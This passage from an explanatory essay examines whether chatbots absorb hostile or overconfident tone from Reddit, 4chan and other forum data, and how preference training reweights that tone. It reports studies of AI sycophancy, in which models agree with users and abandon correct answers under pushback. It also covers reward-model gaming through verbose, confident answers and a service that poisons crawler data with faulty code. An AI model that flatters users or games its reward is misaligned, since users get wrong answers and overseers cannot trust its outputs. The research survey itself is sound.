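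The two kinds of phrase together appeared 540 times per million words of answers, or about once every 1,850 words. The researchers searched for a limited set of phrases, so the true rate of hedging must be higher. Still, most sentences in those answers were probably plain statements, which can sound certain without any marker. Stack Exchange is also an unusually careful site, where other users vote on answers and point out mistakes. People arguing about politics may hedge much less, but we can't tell from a count on a technical site. The impression that web discussion is confident is reasonable, but little measurement supports it so far.

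### How much of it models read

Reddit has supplied training data both indirectly, through links, and directly, through its own posts and comments. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The text came from those news stories, blog posts and other pages, and didn't include the Reddit comments about them. Dolma, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI, does include Reddit posts and comments, which make up about 3% of it, or roughly 90 billion of its 3 trillion tokens.

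If 1% of that Reddit text were toxic, the toxic text would make up about 0.03% of Dolma, or some 900 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 15 years to read it. So a model can be trained on plenty of examples of abuse even when only a tiny share of its training set is abusive.

Separate collections of Reddit text matter less than they used to. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Organize the Web* that developers need trillions of tokens and get most of them by crawling the web. Open-source researchers typically start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which forum threads are mixed with everything else. Two large open datasets built this way, FineWeb and DataComp-LM (DCLM), came with no summary of the kinds of pages they contained.

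Wettig and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to sort pages by topic and format, and applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Their "comment section" format also covers discussion forums, because the language model that provided the labels did not reliably distinguish the two. Question-and-answer forums are a separate format.

### What the filters keep

Developers usually score each crawled page with a quality filter and train only on the highest-scoring pages. Wettig and colleagues compared two such filters, keeping 29 billion of 200 billion tokens in their experiments. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value, while DCLM's filter scores how closely the page's words and word pairs resemble those in a collection of good examples.

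Both filters raised the share of question-and-answer forums, tutorials, reference articles and academic writing. DCLM's filter kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu's. Developers have a practical reason to want some of this material. When the researchers searched for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the resulting mix gave extra weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums.

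The share of comment text doesn't show which comments survive filtering. Wettig and colleagues tested how much the mix mattered by copying each filter's proportions of topics and formats but picking pages at random within them. Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave 84% of that filter's improvement in average test scores. For DCLM's filter it was only 35%, so most of its benefit seems to come from choosing particular pages within each type.

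That filter may affect tone. Its good examples were mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Suppose a crawl contains two comments on whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon: "lol no, google it" and "The wall is very long but only a few metres wide, so from the Moon it would be far too thin to see." The second looks much more like the filter's examples. The text such a filter keeps for training may therefore contain less jeering and more fluent, unhedged explanation, some of it in the style of an earlier chatbot. This is an inference from the filter's design, since Wettig and colleagues sorted pages by type and did not score their tone.

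A filter of this sort doesn't check whether the explanation is right, either. Zhang and colleagues tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Two-thirds of the samples had invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, close to the 95.0% for genuine code. The pipeline was designed for code, so results for prose may differ, but such a filter would probably miss confident mistakes that are well formatted.

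Some developers also remove toxic pages. Google's C4, an early example of a dataset filtered this way, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. This is a crude way to filter forum threads. If 1% of comments were toxic and randomly distributed, a page with 100 comments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Real toxic comments cluster, which lowers that figure, but Avalle and colleagues also found that longer threads tend to have a higher proportion of them. A page-level filter can therefore remove a long, mostly civil discussion because of one swear word and keep a short one in which everybody is condescending. A filter that uses a toxicity classifier will have the same trouble detecting polite contempt as the classifier itself.

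### What companies buy and what they disclose

In 2024 Reddit made deals to sell access to its users' writing to Google, for a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI. A licence lets a company use the comments, but it doesn't show whether the company trained on them, how many passed its filters, or how often they appeared in training. A company may also want Reddit's text for search and retrieval, which is how the glue advice reached Google's summaries.

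The leading closed laboratories do not publish the share of forum text in their training sets, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built its training set. Outsiders can sometimes work out a little about the make-up of a private training set. Wettig and colleagues mention a method that infers it from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. Web discussion plausibly forms a substantial part of the training text for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but nobody outside the companies can say how large a part.

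## What models learn from online discussion before human feedback

To find out whether models pick up the tone of their training text, researchers have to look at what the models write. The result depends on what "inherit" means, and a model could inherit hostility from online discussion in four ways:

- By rate: it is hostile about as often as its training text. If one comment in a hundred was an insult, about one in a hundred of its own comments will be.
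- By context: it is hostile where the text so far makes hostility likely, such as at the end of an angry thread about the Great Wall of China, and civil elsewhere.
- On request: it can write an insult when somebody asks for one.
- By default: it is hostile to a user who has asked an ordinary question in an ordinary tone.

Complaints about chatbots are mostly about hostility by default. The other three kinds could all be present in a model that is never hostile unless provoked. A very good text predictor should inherit hostility both by context and by rate, because if it matches the tone of each thread, it will also match the average. But insults are rare in replies to polite questions, so we would learn little from either result about how the model responds to a polite user. A base model has no default voice to test, so researchers can only give it a neutral opening or turn it into a chat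 model first.

The least doubtful of the four kinds of inheritance is a model's ability to produce this tone on request. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable internal directions for traits including rudeness within the first 0.22% of a small Olmo 3 model's pretraining.

### Siding with the hostile speaker

The best early evidence that models pick up their tone from the conversation they are given predates ChatGPT. In *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had two models write the next reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads. DialoGPT was a small model trained on 147 million Reddit threads, after its developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases. GPT-3, a far larger base model, was given each thread with an opening line describing it as a Reddit conversation. To create the ToxiChat dataset, crowdworkers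 then labelled each comment and reply as offensive or safe and recorded whether it agreed with those before it.

The researchers chose many hostile threads to see how models behave among hostile people. Half of the sample came from communities with a reputation for toxicity, and a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive in half of the threads. Even so, GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies (19%) and DialoGPT 179 (9%), and both models were less offensive than the Reddit users. DialoGPT's filtering had removed swearing more thoroughly than offensiveness. Profanity appeared in 3% of its offensive replies, compared with 66% of those by Reddit users.

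Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people mostly avoid replying to an offensive comment unless they share its view. Both models had learned this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

So the models inherited a habit of siding with hostile speakers. If someone writes, "Only a moron thinks you can't see the Great Wall from the Moon," a model with this habit is relatively likely to answer "lol, right?" (both lines are invented). The reply agrees with the commenter and joins in insulting people who aren't there. That is almost the opposite of the complaint that chatbots pick fights with their users. The models also wrote direct insults, which made up most of their offensive replies and were aimed more often at individuals than at demographic groups.

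Facebook trained a third chatbot, Blender, on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on about 5,000 polite conversations. On 250 threads ending in an offensive comment, human judges found 14% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often, in 26% of its replies compared with 21% of DialoGPT's, typically with openings like "I know right?"

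Blender's training on polite conversations seems to have reduced its open rudeness a good deal, but its tendency to agree only a little, if at all. Blender agreed more often than DialoGPT, but it also disagreed twice as often (14% against 7%), probably because it was the larger model and more of its replies made sense. Among replies that took a side, 64% of Blender's agreed, compared with 75% of DialoGPT's.

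The stance labels are unreliable. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.22, and only 0.18 for the models' replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowdworkers also judged a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible in context. The finding about human users is better supported, since an automatic analysis of 5 million threads also found Reddit users about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. Both models are long out of date, and the study is now mainly useful as a record of what training on nearly raw Reddit data produced.

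### Agreement before reinforcement learning

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic models for sycophancy. They gave the models questions on which people disagree, such as political ones, along with the user's own view, and checked whether the answer followed that view. They tested versions with different amounts of reinforcement learning, including none. Large base models already tended to agree with the user, and reinforcement learning made little difference.

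Perez and colleagues suggested that the sycophancy came from the many conversations in web text between people with similar views, for instance on Reddit. ToxiChat offers some support for this, since agreement was roughly four times as common as disagreement across its labelled pairs of comments, though most pairs showed neither. A model may therefore learn from forums to agree with the previous speaker. But this remains a guess, because Perez and colleagues did not train a model without such conversations to see whether the sycophancy went away. They also tested inheritance by context only for agreement and did not measure hostility.

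Later results conflicted. In 2023, Google researchers found sycophancy in their larger base models, and more of it after training on example answers. That year, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or none. Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 saved versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions.

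In one test, the question followed a line such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards B, and shifted further when the line was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. This is the behaviour closest to what Perez and colleagues measured, and it comes from pretraining. Not all of the shift is deference, because the line "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

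In the other test, the model answered first and the user then objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always on the questions where they had been surest. Every chat model gave up correct answers more often than its own base model. On questions where the released models had been least sure, they gave up correct answers more than half the time. This didn't require training on human preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave in the most, and preference training reduced this tendency.

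The base models may repeat their answers simply because an answer already in the text is likely to appear again, rather than because they imitate forum users who never concede a point. The test recorded only a letter, so it can't show whether a base model would have defended its answer rudely. The models were also mostly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They date from a time when the web already contained many ChatGPT conversations, so they may have learned some of their deference from earlier chatbots, though that can't explain the 2022 result, which came too early.

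In the same experiment, before anyone pushed back, the base models favored their chosen answers by much smaller margins than their chat versions did. These margins reflect internal confidence, not tone, but they are weak evidence against the idea that pretraining alone makes models as overconfident as the commenters in their training data.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

All these studies used training text as the researchers found it. To show that hostile text causes hostile output, researchers have to vary the amount of hostile text and hold everything else constant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Their clean text was C4, the filtered web text described earlier. Their toxic text came from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for having few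 rules.

They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per model. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and benign statements about minority groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of unfinished sentences meant to test whether a model will continue them in a toxic way. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

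This experiment mainly tests whether models become more toxic as toxic text makes up more of their training data. The untreated models did, up to a 4chan share of 20%. A model trained with no 4chan text scored 41 on ToxiGen and 31 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while one trained with 10% scored 50 and 46. The 4chan text does not fully explain these scores. The model trained without it presumably produced toxic output because many of the prompts invite toxic continuations and C4 is not perfectly clean.

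Li and colleagues then compared several methods for removing toxicity, using both the clean model and the 10% model. They tried a written instruction to be respectful and unbiased, training on example answers, and DPO, the kind of preference training used for Olmo 3. Their main method was steering, which aims to make the text less toxic by changing some of the model's internal numbers as it writes.

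| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean model | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
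| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 10% 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. DPO hardly changed the clean model, but it cut the 10% model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts by 33 points. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher percentages, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts.

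Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. The 10% model's prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23 under strong steering but only to 2.65 under weak steering, so weak steering is more practical. With weak steering, the 10% model scored lower on toxicity than the clean model did after DPO or training on example answers, though DPO on the 10% model scored lower still on Real Toxicity Prompts. The weakly steered model also scored lower than two methods by other researchers that attach a toxicity label to each text during pretraining. Those methods scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

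### Why more hostile text might make hostility easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain this with the way models store concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept inside a model as a direction, a particular pattern of change in its internal numbers. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so some must overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated things, and pushing against it will disturb those as well. They measure the overlap like this:

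entanglement of a concept = the largest |cosine| between its direction and any other concept's direction

The cosine is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for two that lie along the same line, so a low value means that the concept stands apart. In a toy model with 12 patterns to store and only 4 dimensions, the average entanglement can't fall below 0.43:

√((12 − 4) ÷ ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43

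When the researchers gave the toy model more examples of a rare group of patterns, those patterns became less entangled, moving closer to the level of the others.

They then looked for the same effect in the Olmo models, using simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text based on one small component of the model at a time. When 4chan text made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers were more accurate on average, but only by about one percentage point. The researchers put more weight on the increase in the number of components that yielded highly accurate classifiers, because steering acts on just the best 30 components. Of the 50 words or word parts closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic for the 4chan model, compared with 6 for the clean one.

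This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't settle it. The 4chan models also saw more text in total, and more conversation, which may account for part of their advantage. Models trained on the same quantity of polite forum posts would be a useful comparison.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say they give a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. Their model was tiny and was trained on less than half a percent as much text as Olmo 3 was in pretraining. 4chan is also far more hostile than most of the forum text in a normal crawl. The experiment mainly tested steering and did not include RLHF with a separate reward model. The prompts were mostly about groups, and Perspective API would miss much polite contempt, so a low score doesn't show that a model would be pleasant to its user. The experiment does show that the hostility of a base model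 is a poor predictor of the hostility of the chatbot built from it.

### Technical forums and popular posts

Ordinary forums seem to have weaker effects than 4chan. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained the base model Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text, about 69 million tokens each time, and then gave each version a personality questionnaire. The questions aren't provocative, so this comes closer to testing what a model inherits by default. The original model scored 3.07 out of 5 on agreeableness. The version trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub scored 2.88, and the version trained on Hacker News (a technology discussion site) and GitHub scored 3.11.

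Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the corrective style of technical forums, with comments such as "You have a syntax error". But the lowest score, 2.86, came from training on American court documents, which are not forum posts. The differences are also small. Answers to individual questions had a standard deviation of more than 1 point, so if the thousand questions were split evenly among five traits, a gap of 0.19 could easily be chance. Extraversion, which includes assertiveness, fell with every kind of text, so these results are not evidence that forum text makes a model more assertive.

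Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found much larger personality changes in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They further trained four existing chat models on posts from Twitter (now X). One set of "junk" posts was short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison set was long, with more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then retrained every model on 5,000 example answers and gave it a multiple-choice personality test that asked what it would do in described situations.

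| Model | Psychopathy: before | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts | Agreeableness: before | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 55.9 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

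Llama's alarming psychopathy score needs two qualifications. The two larger Qwen models scored almost the same after either kind of post. And about half of the rise in Llama's score also occurred after the long, ignored posts, so popularity and brevity can't be the whole cause. Further training on almost any text can weaken the effects of post-training. Llama also became more willing to follow harmful instructions after the long, ignored posts, which suggests that some of this weakening occurred. In that case, Llama was losing behavior it learned in post-training as well as, or instead of, learning new behavior from X.

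The tone of the posts doesn't explain the results well either. The short, popular posts were slightly more toxic than the comparison set, with average scores of 0.052 and 0.031 out of 1. In a second version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues had an AI model sort posts by content, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar posts as junk. The toxicity gap was wider there (0.054 against 0.017), yet Llama scored higher on agreeableness after the junk (82.0) than after the better posts (70.6). Its psychopathy score was also higher after the junk, so the two measures don't show a consistent change in character. The experiment does test the model's default behaviour, but choosing a cold-hearted option in a test is different from being rude in conversation.

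The researchers tried to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular posts by increasing the retraining from 5,000 example answers to 50,000 and, separately, by further pretraining it on C4. The example answers helped more, but the best repaired models still scored 17 percentage points below the original on science questions answered with written reasoning, and 9 points below it on finding information in long texts. They also scored 17 points worse on risky responses to harmful requests. These figures don't cover personality, so they don't show whether more example answers would have made Llama agreeable again. The researchers did not try RLHF as a repair.

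## How preference training shifts tone, and whose preferences it follows

RLHF differs from the repairs that Xing and colleagues tried. Training on example answers gives a model new text to imitate, whereas RLHF makes some of the replies it can already write more common. The resulting tone depends on what the raters liked and on how the model was likely to reply before RLHF. A short formula combines these two factors and shows how training might make a chatbot both politer and more certain, make it ruder, or hardly change it.

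### Turning choices into scores

A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same message, where somebody preferred one reply to the other. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, give the usual loss for one pair, meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good is the reward model's score for the preferred reply, r_bad is its score for the other one, e is about 2.718, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a labeller preferred a courteous correction of the Great Wall user to a jeering one. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two replies equally, 0.13 if it scores the courteous reply two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the jeering reply two points higher. Training therefore raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's, and does so most strongly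 when the reward model ranks the replies in the wrong order.

Behind this loss is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with this probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages.

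The labeller doesn't give a reason for the choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists tone, honesty, length, format and taste among the things a single number has to cover, along with the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen. If the courteous replies in the data are also the unhedged ones, those pairs don't show which quality the labellers preferred, and the reward model may reward both.

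### What reinforcement learning aims for

The chat model then trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is usually the version trained on example answers. The aim is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over replies that the new model writes, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. If training could set the probability of every possible reply freely, the best solution would be:

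new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

- x is the conversation so far, and y is one complete reply to it.
- old(y | x) and new(y | x) are the probabilities of that reply before and after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply.
- exp means e raised to the power in brackets.
- Z(x) is the sum of old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) over all replies, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

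The proof rewrites the quantity to maximise as β × log Z(x) minus β × KL(new ‖ solution), where "solution" is the distribution in the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second reaches its minimum, zero, only when the new model matches the solution exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same result with 1/β in place of β, so a large β means strong training in that paper but gentle training here.

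### A worked example

Suppose a model has four ways of answering the Great Wall user. The numbers are invented, and β is 1.

| Reply | Before | Reward from polite labellers | After | Reward from a crowd that likes jibes | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, plain | 30% | 2 | 62.1% | 1 | 25.5% |
| Polite, hedged | 40% | 1 | 30.4% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Hostile, plain | 25% | 0 | 7.0% | 2 | 57.8% |
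| Hostile, hedged | 5% | −1 | 0.5% | 1 | 4.2% |

With the polite labellers, the polite, plain reply gets 0.30 × e², or 2.22. The other three products are 1.09, 0.25 and 0.02, so the total, Z, is 3.57. Dividing 2.22 by 3.57 gives 62%.

Hostile replies fall from 30% to 7.5%, while unhedged replies rise from 55% to 69% because these labellers also gave them an extra point. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in real preference data tend to give lower ratings to replies that express uncertainty.

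If the labellers had left out that extra point and given every polite reply 2 and every hostile reply 0, the share of unhedged replies would have fallen to 45%. Most of the hostile replies were unhedged, so removing hostility alone would have made this model sound less sure.

Training the same starting model on ratings from raters who like jibes raises the share of hostile replies to 62% and the share of unhedged replies to 83%. Only the raters differ between the two cases, since the forum text in the model's training data is the same.

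The result also depends on β, where a lower value means stronger training. With the polite labellers, hostile replies fall only to 16% when β is 2. They fall to 1.3% when β is 0.5, but 85% of replies at that setting are unhedged. Stronger training amplifies everything the labellers liked, including preferences the developers never noticed.

### When the starting point is hostile

The same labellers can have much less effect in a different conversation. Suppose the message comes at the end of a vicious thread, where 95% of the model's replies start out hostile, and polite replies have a reward two points higher. The odds of a hostile reply start at 19 to 1. Training divides them by e², or about 7.4, to give 2.6 to 1, so 72% of replies are still hostile. In a conversation where only 5% start out hostile, the same reward would leave fewer than 1% hostile.

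The rate of hostile replies in the angry thread would fall to 50% if the reward gap were 2.9 points, which under Bradley-Terry means that raters choose the polite reply 95% of the time. For the rate to fall to 5%, they would have to choose it 99.7% of the time. A model can therefore be pleasant to ordinary users and still reply with hostility in an angry thread, even though its raters consistently preferred politeness.

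Training with a reward model can also make hostility more common even when hostile replies score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when exp(r ÷ β) has a higher average among replies with the trait than among replies without it. Here r is a reply's score, and a smaller β means stronger training. The exponential lets a few very high scores outweigh many low ones. Suppose 30% of replies are hostile before training. Every polite reply scores 1, nine-tenths of hostile replies score 0, and the rest are witty put-downs that score 4, so hostile replies average only 0.4. Gentle training (β = 4) lowers the hostile share to 28%, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 50%, and most of those hostile replies are witty put-downs.

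### Where real training departs from the ideal

There are too many possible replies to list and reweight, so training works from samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, as only an approximate way to reach the ideal reweighting. A one-in-a-million reply has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples, so training may never penalise it directly.

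A model also can't adjust each reply separately, because the same internal numbers produce all of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in the ideal case, every reply the starting model could give keeps some probability. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a real model cannot represent the ideal distribution and β is small, training tends to put nearly all the probability on a few successful outputs. That analysis concerns pass-or-fail rewards, but a chatbot that opens every correction with the same cheerful sentence may show a milder form of the same effect.

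The penalty for drifting can also be programmed incorrectly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of programming it. One has no effect on average. Another, used in the popular newer algorithm GRPO, steers training towards an unintended target, though training remained stable in their tests. Adding a simple estimate of the drift to the reward gave the correct adjustments and was also stable. The tests used mathematics and general reasoning problems, so the effect on tone is unknown.

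The largest gap is probably between the reward model and the people it stands for. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a chat model to score well on the smaller ones. The chat model's scores from the smaller models kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example of how a chat model can earn a high score without being more helpful. Lowering β below a certain point therefore won't produce more of what people wanted, and it may make answers sound more confident than people wanted.

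### Labellers, users and leaderboard voters

Raters' preferences can also conflict with accuracy. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chat model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the model agree more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and correct the user more often on the others.

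They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. A hired labeller has little reason to mind when a reply corrects a stranger's mistake about the Great Wall, but the stranger may mind a good deal. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a riskier source of feedback than paid labellers, because users are rating replies to their own messages. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 is consistent with this, though that update included other changes too. According to Lambert, users in side-by-side trials preferred the sycophantic version, while expert testers said that something "felt off".

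That same month, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote. Lambert describes its answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic. The special version reached second place, but when the site later ranked the version Meta had released, that one placed far down the list. Meta seems to have thought that a gushing tone would win votes, and that tone is very different from the combative one common in online discussion.

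### Learning from online votes

Forum users can also influence a chatbot as raters. Sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange let readers vote comments up or down, which gives developers millions of free comparisons. A model trained on these votes could learn what those readers prefer without imitating any of the comments.

In early work at Anthropic, Askell and colleagues first trained their reward models on 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. In each Reddit pair, the comment with more upvotes counted as better. The researchers used only Reddit communities they thought had good material, such as Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians.

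The reward models then trained on much smaller sets of examples for particular tasks. The earlier round generally let them learn these tasks from fewer examples. After 500 further pairs, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate if the earlier round had told them only that one text was good and the other bad, rather than giving exact rankings. The researchers suspect that models trained on exact rankings had to unlearn some of them. This describes Anthropic's methods in 2021 and doesn't show that Reddit votes shaped the tone of any later Claude model.

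The best-known public collection is the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built from 385,000 pairs of comments in 18 Reddit communities, covering subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments get more votes simply because more people see them, so a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher. Researchers were still using the dataset in 2026, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

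Its creators acknowledge that the preferences come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male and mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. These users can see a comment's current score before voting, and a high score attracts more votes. The preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and most comments cite no sources. Standards also differ between unrelated communities, so the creators warn that a model trained on cooking votes will predict votes about cars poorly. Comment length explains some of the preferences but not all, according to *Data Checklist* (2024).

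The dataset is a poor guide to what Reddit users think of hostility. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose well-moderated communities with rules against harassment, and both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2, so an insult that readers had voted down never appears as the rejected comment. A reward model can learn from these pairs that people like a clear explanation of how to bone a chicken, but the pairs contain few examples of readers penalizing abuse.

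In an older experiment with a less selective sample, Snell and colleagues (2022) trained small GPT-2 models on 4 million Reddit comments (*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*). They scored replies with a toxicity filter that gave 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. Models trained to win upvotes scored as more toxic than a model that only imitated the comments, averaging −5.0 compared with −3.5.

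The crowd's apparent taste for jibes may not explain this result. In the same experiment, a model trained only to avoid toxicity scored 9.1 out of 10 on an automatic predictor of upvotes, compared with 4.9 for the imitator, so polite comments could evidently be popular. The upvote models' toxicity scores also did not vary at all, so these models may have settled on a narrow range of comments that the filter happened to flag.

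### KARMA

The most direct recent test is *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), which aimed to make chatbots better at judging what suits a social setting. Its reward model learned from about 400,000 comments in some 14,000 Reddit communities. Unlike the pairwise models above, it takes one comment in its context and estimates the probability that readers will reward it. A comment counted as rewarded if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. Taken literally, this rule sets a low bar for replies to unpopular comments. A reply to a comment with a score of −10 needs only −4.

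The reward model was about 71% accurate on comments it had not seen. Scott and Roberts then used it to train six models with PPO that had previously learned only to predict text. In one condition the models replied to prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and in the other to Reddit threads. Toxicity is the average score on Real Toxicity Prompts, where lower is better. Truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where higher (less negative) is better.

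| Model | Toxicity: before | After chat prompts | After Reddit threads | Truthfulness: before | After chat prompts | After Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
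| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

After training on chat prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in LLaMA 8B. After training on Reddit threads, it rose in three models and fell in three. Reddit's votes therefore didn't generally make these models abusive, even though Reddit has plenty of abuse. Scott and Roberts attribute the less reliable results from the Reddit threads to direct exposure to Reddit text.

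The limit on how far KARMA's rewards can shift the odds may be another reason. Its rewards run from 0 to 1 and its β was 0.5, so under the reweighting formula they can multiply the odds of one reply against another by at most e², or about 7.4. The same factor left 72% of replies hostile in the angry thread. The reward model also scores replies in context, and may have learned that people like a sharp reply in a quarrel but not after a polite request for help. Nobody has checked either explanation.

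Reddit's votes may not have caused the improvement on chat prompts. Scott and Roberts didn't train the same models on the same prompts with a different reward, so practice at replying to polite messages might have been enough to produce it. They report a significant drop in toxicity (p < 0.01), but a paired Wilcoxon test on six pairs of averages can't give a p-value below 0.016, so they must have tested scores broken down further than these averages.

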